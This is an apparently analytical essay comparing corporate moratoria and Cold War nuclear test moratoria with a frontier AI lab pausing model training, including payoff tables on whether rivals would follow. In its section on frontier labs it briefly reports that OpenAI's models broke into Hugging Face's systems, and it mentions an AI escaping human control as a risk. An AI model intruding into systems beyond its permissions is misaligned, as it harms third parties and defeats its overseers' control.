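In September 1986, DuPont broke with other producers and supported international limits on CFCs. Its scientists had just found that growing production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont backed the treaty, but when three US senators asked it to stop making CFCs altogether, its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. He wrote on 4 March 1988 that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

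On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. DuPont's Mack McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and a colleague immediately recommended cutting production. On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

Heckert presented this as keeping a promise. He said DuPont had waited for hard evidence, and when it appeared "we didn't hesitate to act". The speed of the reversal supports his account, as does Falkner's observation that the panel's report was not conclusive and called for no particular policy. DuPont could therefore have gone on defending the treaty's milder limits, as most of its customers did.

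However, Maxwell and Briscoe show that stopping CFC production had become good business for DuPont. The two most common CFCs had made little profit since the late 1970s. DuPont expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price and face fewer competitors, but customers wouldn't buy them while cheap CFCs were available, so it needed governments to restrict CFCs first. CFCs also accounted for less than 2% of DuPont's revenue, according to the company's later account in Reliable Plant's *DuPont advocates accelerated phaseout of HCFCs*. The panel's findings probably explain why DuPont acted that month, but it was willing to act largely because of the market for substitutes.

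DuPont took a risk when it decided in 1988 to phase out CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that replacements for the main uses were at least five years away, and that one promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. But DuPont limited the risk by giving no timetable at first, and then by making its timetable conditional. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that, according to a spokeswoman, DuPont expected to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop nontoxic substitutes and a way to mass-produce them.

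DuPont's rivals were also moving away from CFCs. One DuPont executive had urged his colleagues to hurry because he thought other producers would announce their withdrawal first. Germany's Hoechst, which got only 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December and stopped production in 1994. From 1990, the treaty required a complete phase-out, so a competitor in a rich country couldn't take over DuPont's customers for long.

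DuPont had brought forward its end date for CFC production to 1996 and then to the end of 1994. But carmakers warned that 140 million cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioning, and the Clinton administration asked DuPont to keep producing through 1995. Supermarket News reported that DuPont agreed, although it had already spent more than $500m on alternatives. A government that depends on a product may be as likely to prolong its production as to stop it.

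### Giving up very little

Monsanto gave up "Terminator" technology before ever selling it. The technology would have made crops produce sterile seed, so farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. In May 1998, Monsanto bid for Delta & Pine Land, a seed company that co-owned the technology, and became the main target of an international campaign against it. On 4 October 1999, after about 18 months of protest and a rebuke from the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, Monsanto's chief executive made a public commitment "not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (Shapiro, 1999), which contains the commitment, described all such technologies as still at the "conceptual or developmental stage".

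The promise therefore cost Monsanto no existing revenue. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, called the technology's commercial potential "uncertain" and noted that the controversy was damaging Monsanto's share price and might scare off potential buyers of the company. Monsanto still planned to continue closely related research on switching other genetic traits on and off, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator*.

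Monsanto promised only not to sell sterile seed, and it never did. Some critics thought it had also promised not to develop the technology. In 2003, a campaigner quoted by GMWatch complained that a Monsanto employee had co-written a paper favouring the technology, despite the company's pledge "not to develop" it. Similarly, a lab that promises not to release a model hasn't promised not to build one.

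In February 2014, CVS, the second-largest American drugstore chain, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores by October, and it stopped about a month early. It expected to lose around $2bn in sales a year. But PBS reported that this was only 1.6% of its revenue, and the company said it had found other opportunities that should make up for the lost profit.

CVS had a commercial motive too. It wanted to provide more health care and planned to expand its walk-in clinics to 1,500 by 2017. Its chief medical officer thought that dropping tobacco would give it a "competitive advantage" in making deals with doctors. Medical associations had long opposed tobacco sales in pharmacies, but no scandal or new law forced CVS to stop. Walgreens, its larger rival, kept selling cigarettes, but CVS has stuck to its decision, presumably because that decision never depended on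 Walgreens doing the same.

Three technology companies made smaller sacrifices within four days in June 2020, during protests over police killings. IBM went first, announcing that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition software, according to *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) by EPIC, a privacy group. Amazon then barred police from using its software for one year. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, 2020).

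IBM's facial recognition business was already minimal (The Hustle, *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*), and Microsoft wasn't selling the technology to police (Statt, *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition to police until Congress passes new privacy*). Amazon gave up more because police were already using its product, but those sales must have been a tiny part of its revenue. Other vendors continued to serve police, so the decisions probably did more to distance the three companies from the technology than to keep police from using it.

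### After the protests

Amazon kept its ban on police use of its facial recognition software after the protests that prompted it had ended. The company had hoped that a year would give Congress time to pass rules, but Congress passed none. In May 2021, a month before the ban was due to expire, Amazon extended it "until further notice", according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. Amazon's employees had been pushing it to scale back the project since 2018, so some of the pressure was internal and didn't end with the protests.

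Microsoft has also kept its restriction, and in 2024 it added a ban on facial recognition by US police to the terms of one of its AI services. IBM's commitment was narrower than it first sounded, because it covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023, IBM signed a contract worth about $70m to build a biometrics system for the British government that would include face matching, which IBM maintained wasn't general purpose.

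Google dropped its restriction altogether. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June, Google published a set of principles that ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9m, less than 0.01% of the revenue of Google's parent company that year. The principles soon threatened to cost more. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10bn over ten years, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would comply. (It also lacked some of the certifications it needed.)

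In February 2025, Google removed the ban from its principles, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then, the market for military AI had grown much larger, and OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military uses.

Google's reversal is a real example of the bottom row of the table near the start of this report, where a promise that was kept when breaking it was worth $10bn was broken when it was worth $50bn. Google's promise was clearly worded and its staff were watching, but the value of breaking it grew. In 2025, Google gave much the same reason that Kaplan gave a year later, when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment.

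### A small and hand-picked sample

| Company and promise | What came first | Revenue at stake | What could replace it | Rivals | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DuPont, CFCs (1975 and 1988) | An aerosol ban, a treaty, then measured ozone loss | Under 2% | Costlier chemicals, still in development | Followed, and the treaty soon bound them | DuPont phased CFCs out, a year later than it had last planned |
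| Monsanto, sterile seed (1999) | 18 months of protest | None yet | Patents and contracts with farmers | Nobody was selling it | Monsanto never sold it |
| CVS, tobacco (2014) | Long-standing medical opposition | 1.6% | Clinics and other health services | Walgreens kept selling | Still in force |
| IBM, facial recognition (2020) | Protests | Minimal | IBM's other products | Other vendors served police | IBM took on a government face-matching contract in 2023 |
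| Amazon, facial recognition (2020) | Protests and staff pressure | Undisclosed, presumably tiny | Amazon's other products | Other vendors served police | Extended without an end date in 2021 |
| Microsoft, facial recognition (2020) | Protests | None from US police | Microsoft's other products | Other vendors served police | Kept, and added to one service's terms in 2024 |
| Google, AI weapons (2018) | Staff protests | Under 0.01% at first, more later | Google's other products | Competitors did military work | Google dropped it in 2025 |

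In every case where the share is known, the product or technology brought in 2% or less of the company's revenue when it made its decision. Pressure from the public, staff or lawmakers preceded every decision except perhaps CVS's. None of the companies gave an outsider the power to enforce its promise. Governments eventually made DuPont's restraint compulsory through a treaty and national law.

Companies often kept up their restraint after the immediate pressure had passed. It seems to have lasted best where the company had a separate reason to continue, such as CVS's plans for health care, or where breaking the promise would have brought in little money. Google dropped its promise after the market it had given up became more attractive.

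Seven cases can't establish a general rule, especially since three of them happened in the same week for the same reason. They are also cases people remember. A company that declined to develop something dangerous may never have announced it, and one that broke a promise would have had every reason to hide it. The table therefore can't show how often corporate moratoria succeed. It is more useful for checking whether any of the successes closely resembles what critics ask of a frontier lab.

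### How close is a frontier lab?

The biggest difference is how much revenue the company gives up. In the earlier example, a lab that stopped training for six months lost between 24% and 62% of the revenue it would otherwise have earned in that period. CVS gave up 1.6% of its revenue and expected to make up the lost profit elsewhere. A lab has no comparable second business, because nearly everything it sells is access to its models.

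A lab that stopped training could keep selling its existing models, so a training halt would be a bit like Monsanto's promise, which also concerned a product still in development. But Monsanto's product had uncertain prospects and was hurting the company's reputation, while a lab would be giving up a model that its customers are waiting for and its investors have already funded.

DuPont offers a more hopeful comparison, because it found a way to profit from giving up CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that regulation usually benefits some companies in an industry more than others, which allows alliances between "the green and the greedy". A lab with unusually good safeguards might gain in the same way from a law that held every lab to the same standard. But DuPont's plan depended on regulation, because customers would otherwise have kept buying cheap CFCs. A lab that promises to pause alone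 has no such protection from a rival selling a more capable model with weaker safeguards.

The evidence would also be different. DuPont stopped after scientists outside the company had measured the loss of ozone, by which time much of the damage was unavoidable. Manufacturers worldwide had produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, and Linden reported in 1993 that the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising until at least 2000. Still, ozone loss was gradual enough for governments to act after seeing it. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no equivalent of the Ozone Trends Panel's report, showing a few percent of the damage while the rest could still be prevented.

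Smaller incidents could partly fill that role. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. This fits the pattern of companies rarely acting on a warning alone. It also suggests that a unilateral commitment is most useful before the first serious incident, when a lab that hasn't made one is least likely to pause.

Google's case is the closest to a lab's competitive position, because it involved the same technology, some of the same rivals and a promise that the company could delete. Google honoured its restriction for more than six years and gave up a chance at a very large contract. A defender of pause promises could fairly argue that a pause promise could also be useful even if the lab abandoned it years later, since a lab that had paused when it needed to might have prevented a disaster. But Google's promise applied from the day it was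 made, whereas a pause promise requires little of a lab until its trigger arrives. If the lab withdraws the promise before then, as Anthropic did, the promise may never have prevented anything.

Most of these companies restricted who could use a technology or what it could be used for. Their decisions are better evidence that a lab might refuse certain customers or hold back a dangerous feature than that it would stop building more capable models. Labs already impose some restrictions of this kind, as when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public. DuPont is the only company in the table that agreed to stop making a product it led the world in producing, and it was already developing the replacement by then.

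## Nuclear test moratoria: when one side stopped first

Unlike CVS, which could stop selling cigarettes whatever Walgreens did, a country that stops testing nuclear weapons cares a great deal what its rivals do, because tests help designers develop new warheads and a rival that keeps testing may get ahead. Governments have still stopped first several times, without a treaty requiring it. One of these moratoria led to a treaty within eight weeks, while another went unanswered for a year and a half.

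### 1958 to 1961: a halt that outlasted its terms

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting all nuclear tests. A few days later, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower asking the United States and Britain, the only other countries that had tested, to do the same. The Soviet Union would consider itself free to resume testing if they refused, according to a press report of the time, *End of Nuclear Tests* (Papers Past).

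Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) replied that it was "peculiar" for Moscow to promise to stop testing just after "a series of tests of unprecedented intensity" and just as the United States was about to start its own. The Americans went ahead with dozens of explosions that spring and summer.

The Soviet announcement put Washington under great political pressure, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Eisenhower then proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect tests, and they met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

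The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop US nuclear testing for a year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). After that, the United States would renew the halt one year at a time if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

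All three countries rushed to test in September and October, so the original Soviet halt lasted only about six months. The Soviet Union also kept testing for a few days after the talks opened on 31 October. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped, and none of the three tested again for almost three years.

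The negotiators spent most of that time arguing about verification. American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the Geneva network would detect less than the experts had thought, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Burr and Montford say this finding turned out to be wrong, but it gave critics of the moratorium an argument, and the Pentagon constantly pressed to resume testing.

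The United States extended its one-year halt by two months and then let it expire. Two days before it expired, Eisenhower declared the country "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any tests in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The United States could therefore have tested from January 1960 without breaking its word, but it didn't test for another 20 months.

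The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and ended the moratorium two days later by exploding a bomb. It carried out 57 tests that year, including one of 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever.

American intelligence analysts tried to explain the Soviet decision to resume testing a week after the announcement, in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought Soviet generals had a growing list of weapons they wanted to test, and that Khrushchev wanted to look tough in the Berlin crisis. They also thought Soviet leaders had probably waited for the United States to resume first and take the blame. The Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for months, and it went ahead when it became clear by July or August that the United States wouldn't resume soon.

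Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) followed on 5 September. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Fear of blame had helped keep the moratorium going after its terms expired, but it didn't stop one side from secretly preparing to leave.

### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, President John F. Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added, "We will not be the first to resume." He also announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

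Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The negotiators finished a treaty on 25 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Khrushchev told the American negotiator that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

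The treaty left out underground tests, which had caused most of the disagreement. American officials had regarded eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He later wrote that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A limited ban avoided the dispute because countries could detect large explosions in the open air without inspectors.

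Kennedy gave up little he wanted to do that summer, because neither country had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and both could continue underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the two countries develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. The treaty was still a major success for public health because it ended most radioactive fallout. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

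### A theory of going first

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something like Kennedy's approach the year before. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. The strategy works like this:

1. The country announces a conciliatory step before taking it, and says that the step is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
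2. It takes the step as announced, without waiting for an agreement. The first steps carry little risk, and later ones carry more only if the rival responds.
3. It openly invites the rival to do something in return, which needn't be the same thing.
4. It persists for a considerable time, even if the rival does nothing or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
5. It keeps the means to retaliate throughout, so that a rival who takes advantage of a step can't gain anything decisive.

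Osgood also wanted the steps to vary. A country might follow a military gesture with a scientific or economic one, so that a deadlock in one area wouldn't end the process. He compared GRIT to courtship, in which each side watches the other and either may lead.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated 1963 as an unplanned trial of this idea and called it the Kennedy experiment. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) summarises his account. Five days after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers, and over the following months the two sides exchanged dozens of gestures, many of them more symbolic than military. Etzioni thought the experiment ended because it was succeeding too well. The Soviet Union had begun to propose its own steps, and Washington had to answer them to avoid spoiling the mood. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an American election was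 approaching.

Kennedy wasn't following Osgood's plan. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he hadn't heard of GRIT until much later, and that Kennedy had no further steps in mind when he gave the speech. That doesn't undermine Etzioni's reading, since a strategy can work even if the person carrying it out doesn't know of it. A bigger problem for that reading is that Kennedy had already arranged the Moscow talks. He, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had been exchanging secret messages, and Burr and Montford credit both the messages and the speech with breaking the deadlock. In December 1962, Khrushchev had written to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013).

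The strongest evidence for Etzioni's argument is Khrushchev's change of position. Until late spring he had refused to consider a limited ban, although the United States had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The speech was not the only cause of this change, but it probably made it easier.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested GRIT in games that resemble Susan and Roberto's joint project, where each player does better by slacking, but both do better if both work than if both slack. Typically, a student plays many rounds against an opponent whose strategy the experimenter has programmed.

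Martin Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test in 1968, using an arms race game. In each round, the players decided how many missiles to convert into factories. A programmed opponent that kept making small conciliatory moves got more cooperation than real players got from each other, but little more than an opponent that matched what the player had done.

Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran a longer series of experiments starting in the 1970s. His GRIT opponent explained that it wanted both sides to do better, announced its cooperative moves in advance, and made them even if the player had just taken advantage of it. If the player kept taking advantage, it retaliated and then offered to cooperate again. In a 1978 experiment, both individuals and small groups cooperated more with this opponent than with one that silently copied their last move. Lindskold and his colleagues later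 found that GRIT also worked on players who had started out competitive.

Susan and Roberto's project shows why going first can be worth trying. If both slack for ten rounds, Susan gets 6 points each round, for a total of 60. If she works throughout and Roberto joins her from the fourth round, she gets 5 points in each of the first three rounds and 7 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 64. If he never joins her, she gets only 50. Going first is a reasonable risk for Susan as long as she can tolerate losing ten points.

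Lindskold's players could immediately see what the other side had done, faced a single opponent, and lost very little in a bad round. Governments usually can't see their position so clearly. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that announcing and persisting help under those conditions, but little evidence about what happens when those conditions are absent.

### Gorbachev gets no answer

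Mikhail Gorbachev followed nearly all of Osgood's steps in 1985. At the end of July, a few months after he became Soviet leader, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined.

The United States didn't join the moratorium. President Ronald Reagan's administration said the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually busy period of testing and could do without tests for a while. It also said the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion as a way to verify testing, but it didn't offer to stop testing.

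Gorbachev extended the moratorium repeatedly while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. In May 1986, he also let private American scientists monitor testing from Soviet soil, which Khrushchev had resisted for years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were installing instruments roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

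This weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, but the administration still opposed one because it also wanted to develop new warheads and explore nuclear-powered lasers for missile defence. In December 1986, Moscow announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, after nearly 19 months without a test.

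The moratorium had more effect on the US Congress. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union continued its own halt. The House dropped the plan shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik that October. The two governments began formal talks on testing in November 1987, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's site. These talks concerned limits on the size of tests, so they were at best a late and partial answer to Gorbachev's offer.

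### 1991 to 1996: most of them stop

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991, announcing a one-year moratorium. By then, the Soviet Union hadn't tested for almost a year, and Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk test site after a popular protest movement. Russia continued the moratorium after the Soviet Union broke up that December.

France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn, the US Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly for safety, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President George H. W. Bush opposed the restrictions but signed the spending bill that contained them. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the law stopped British tests too.

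In July 1993, President Bill Clinton extended the American halt on the understanding that no other country would test. China kept testing and exploded a bomb that October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible resumption but didn't test, much as Eisenhower had held off in November 1958. The United States conducted none of the 15 tests that the law allowed.

France resumed testing in September 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac. The tests provoked boycotts of French goods and riots in Tahiti, and France stopped for good in January 1996 after six tests. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day.

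Negotiations on a complete test ban had begun in January 1994. They mattered more than in earlier decades because countries without nuclear weapons wanted a ban in return for giving up such weapons permanently, which they agreed to do in May 1995. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, and all five established nuclear powers signed it that month.

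The American law allowed testing to resume if another country tested, as India and Pakistan did in 1998. The United States could legally have resumed at any time since then, but it hadn't done so by October 2026.

### Restraint under strain

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) still isn't in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, either haven't done so or have withdrawn their ratification. But it has 188 signatories and no country is openly violating it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, most recently in 2017.

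Donald Trump said on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, an American official accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China denied the accusation and called it a pretext, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute. The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), recorded two seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, and both events were far below that level. A country can also muffle a test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity. Liang cites an estimate that this reduces the apparent size of an explosion in rock by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne test might look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. On-site inspections could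 help, but the treaty provides for them only once it comes into force.

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to agree on interim voluntary checks at their test sites. In October 2026, the United States and China were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026). On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

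*Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports that the experts interviewed agreed that other countries would follow if the United States resumed testing, and could use the opportunity to catch up. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear explosions, so it loses less than its rivals when everyone stops. The UN's disarmament chief also warned of reciprocal tests (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that the Russian authorities blame Washington for the test ban treaty's failure to come into force.

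### Did going first change anything?

Sceptics think these moratoria achieved much less than they appear to have. They argue that countries paused when they had just finished a series of tests or already wanted a treaty, and then took credit for restraint. Much of the record fits this view. The Soviet Union stopped in March 1958 after an intense series, both superpowers had tested heavily before 1963, and China stopped the day after its last planned test.

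Governments also knew that a moratorium made good publicity. In 1954, Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting one could put the Soviets "on the spot", at a time when "everybody seems to think that we're skunks". The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz sympathised with unilateral gestures, but argued in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the strategy treated the Cold War as a problem of will and fear, when the two sides had real conflicts of interest. Reagan's response to Gorbachev supports his argument. The Reagan administration could see that the Soviets had stopped testing, but it still wanted to test.

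The sceptics' explanation doesn't cover everything. The United States stopped in October 1958 before finishing its test series, and did not resume when the Soviet Union tested in the first days of the talks. If it had resumed that week, the three-year pause might never have happened. A lack of useful tests also doesn't explain why the United States didn't test after 1992, since its own law allowed 15 more.

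The fairest conclusion is that a first move can help two sides reach an outcome that both can already tolerate, and can make it embarrassing to be the one who leaves. There is little evidence that it persuades a rival who wants to keep going. The conditions that helped are fairly consistent:

| First move | Could rivals detect a breach? | What it cost to answer | Were talks under way? | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
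| Soviet Union, March 1958 | In the air, yes; underground, often not | The US would have had to cancel a planned series | No | The US and Britain kept testing |
| United States, August 1958 | The same, but experts now agreed on a network | Less, after a summer of tests | Due to start in October | A three-power halt of almost three years, after a rush of tests |
| United States, June 1963 | Yes, for tests in the air | Little, because underground tests could continue | Yes | A treaty in eight weeks |
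| Soviet Union, August 1985 | Mostly, and better from 1986 | The US would have had to give up weapons research it wanted | Not on a ban | No halt |
| Soviet Union, October 1991 | Mostly | Less, with the Cold War over | On a complete ban, from 1994 | France and the US stopped within a year; China took nearly five |

The two moves of 1958 are the most useful to compare, because they involved the same three countries and were only five months apart. By August, the experts had agreed that detection was feasible, a date for talks had been proposed, and the Americans had finished most of their tests. These three conditions changed at about the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

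The number of parties also mattered. Only three countries had to agree in 1958 and 1963, and the 1963 treaty could survive without France and China because neither was close to matching the superpowers. In the 1990s, five had to agree, and the last took years to join.

A halt in AI training shares some of these conditions. It involves fairly few parties, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models, although some are in China. A lab can reverse a halt by restarting the training run, and it keeps its existing models during the halt, as the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. A delay of a few weeks is cheap for a large lab, but a six-month halt would cost it billions of dollars.

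Detection is much harder for AI training than for nuclear tests. A large nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries. AI labs can use the same chips to train a new model or serve customers, and the two look much alike from outside a data centre. People learned of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mainly because the companies announced them. Embedded evaluators could monitor a pause, as the American seismologists did in Kazakhstan, but only at labs that let them in.

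AI labs also have no clear equivalent of the Geneva or Moscow talks. Neither Amodei's proposed waiting period nor the labs' promises to work with outside auditors is a negotiation over a joint halt. In this respect, a lab that stopped training today would be closer to Gorbachev's position in 1985 than to Kennedy's in 1963.

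## Whether rivals would follow a lab that stopped first

Anthropic expects rivals to continue if one lab pauses alone, much as the United States kept testing nuclear weapons during Gorbachev's moratorium. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that one lab could stop immediately but would accomplish little. The pause "would change who the front-runner is", but would not start the wider deliberation that the world lacks. The company's current Responsible Scaling Policy is based on the same view.

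Williams and Freund, who reviewed that policy for GovAI, are more hopeful about a lab pausing first. They say a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted wider action. The AI Futures Project also wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

### What a lone pause might do

An example with three labs illustrates Anthropic's case. If the most careful lab stops for six months, one with weaker safeguards will probably still build a dangerous model, perhaps a little later.

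Amodei thinks the careful lab would also lose influence over its competitors. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company.

But Amodei concedes in a footnote that it also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz replies that a leading lab also pushes its rivals to build faster. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them makes up for the extra speed.

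The best argument for a pause as a signal is that it would cost so much more than another warning. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out. A leading lab that gave up $10bn or more in sales would be much harder to ignore. It might not need to persuade its rivals at all if it persuaded legislators, who could then make every lab stop. (Gorbachev's moratorium, too, got further with the House of Representatives than with Reagan.)

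The AI Futures Project believes that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks the two countries will probably need a deal. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

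This argument supports a national pause better than a pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google carried on, the Chinese government would learn something about Anthropic but very little about the United States. A lone pause would help with China mainly if it first changed the minds of US policymakers.

### Two games

Whether rivals would follow depends on what they want. Two tables can make this precise for labs A and B, which can each race or stop. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented.

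In the first game, both labs would rather stop together than race together, but each likes racing alone best of all:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B races | B stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A races | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A stops | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Labs A and B face the same choice as Susan and Roberto in their joint project. If A races, B gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. If A stops, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. B therefore races whatever A does, so pausing alone only lowers A's score from 2 to 1.

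In the other game, as with Farrell and Rabin's two hunters, each lab likes stopping together best:

| Stag hunt | B races | B stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A races | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A stops | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A races, B still races, because it gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. But if A stops, B gets 4 by stopping and 3 by racing, so it stops too. Two labs with these preferences could race for years, each waiting for the other, and a visible pause by either would end the race.

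A lab usually can't tell which game its rival is playing. Suppose lab A would get a payoff of 4 if it stopped first and lab B followed, 1 if it stopped and B didn't, and 2 if it carried on. Stopping first is then worthwhile if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B would follow. If there were four rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause by racing, and their decisions were independent, A would need to be about 76% confident that each would follow (0.76⁴ is roughly one-third).

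Rivals' decisions probably aren't independent, because some labs may be waiting for others. Suppose lab B would pause once one competitor had, lab C once two had, and lab D once three had. If lab A paused, the other three would follow. But if B instead needed two competitors to pause first, A would remain alone, even though C and D were as willing as before. A small difference in one lab's willingness can therefore decide whether a pause spreads.

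Whether a lab is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks the next models are. A lab that expects a lone racer to win an enormous prize is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it expects a lone racer to lose control of its own model, racing alone looks much less attractive, and the lab may be in a stag hunt. So a pause might also work by changing rivals' minds about the danger, especially if the lab that stopped published what had alarmed it.

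### The lead a lab would spend

If a lab pauses and its rivals don't, how much it loses depends on how far ahead it was. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If a lab with a three-month lead halted all its capabilities work for six months and its rivals kept up their pace, it would end up three months behind. If every American lab stopped for six months and Chinese labs didn't, the American lead would shrink to between zero and six months. A lone pause can therefore provide some time for security work or negotiation, but far too little to solve alignment if that takes many years, as the AI Futures Project thinks it will.

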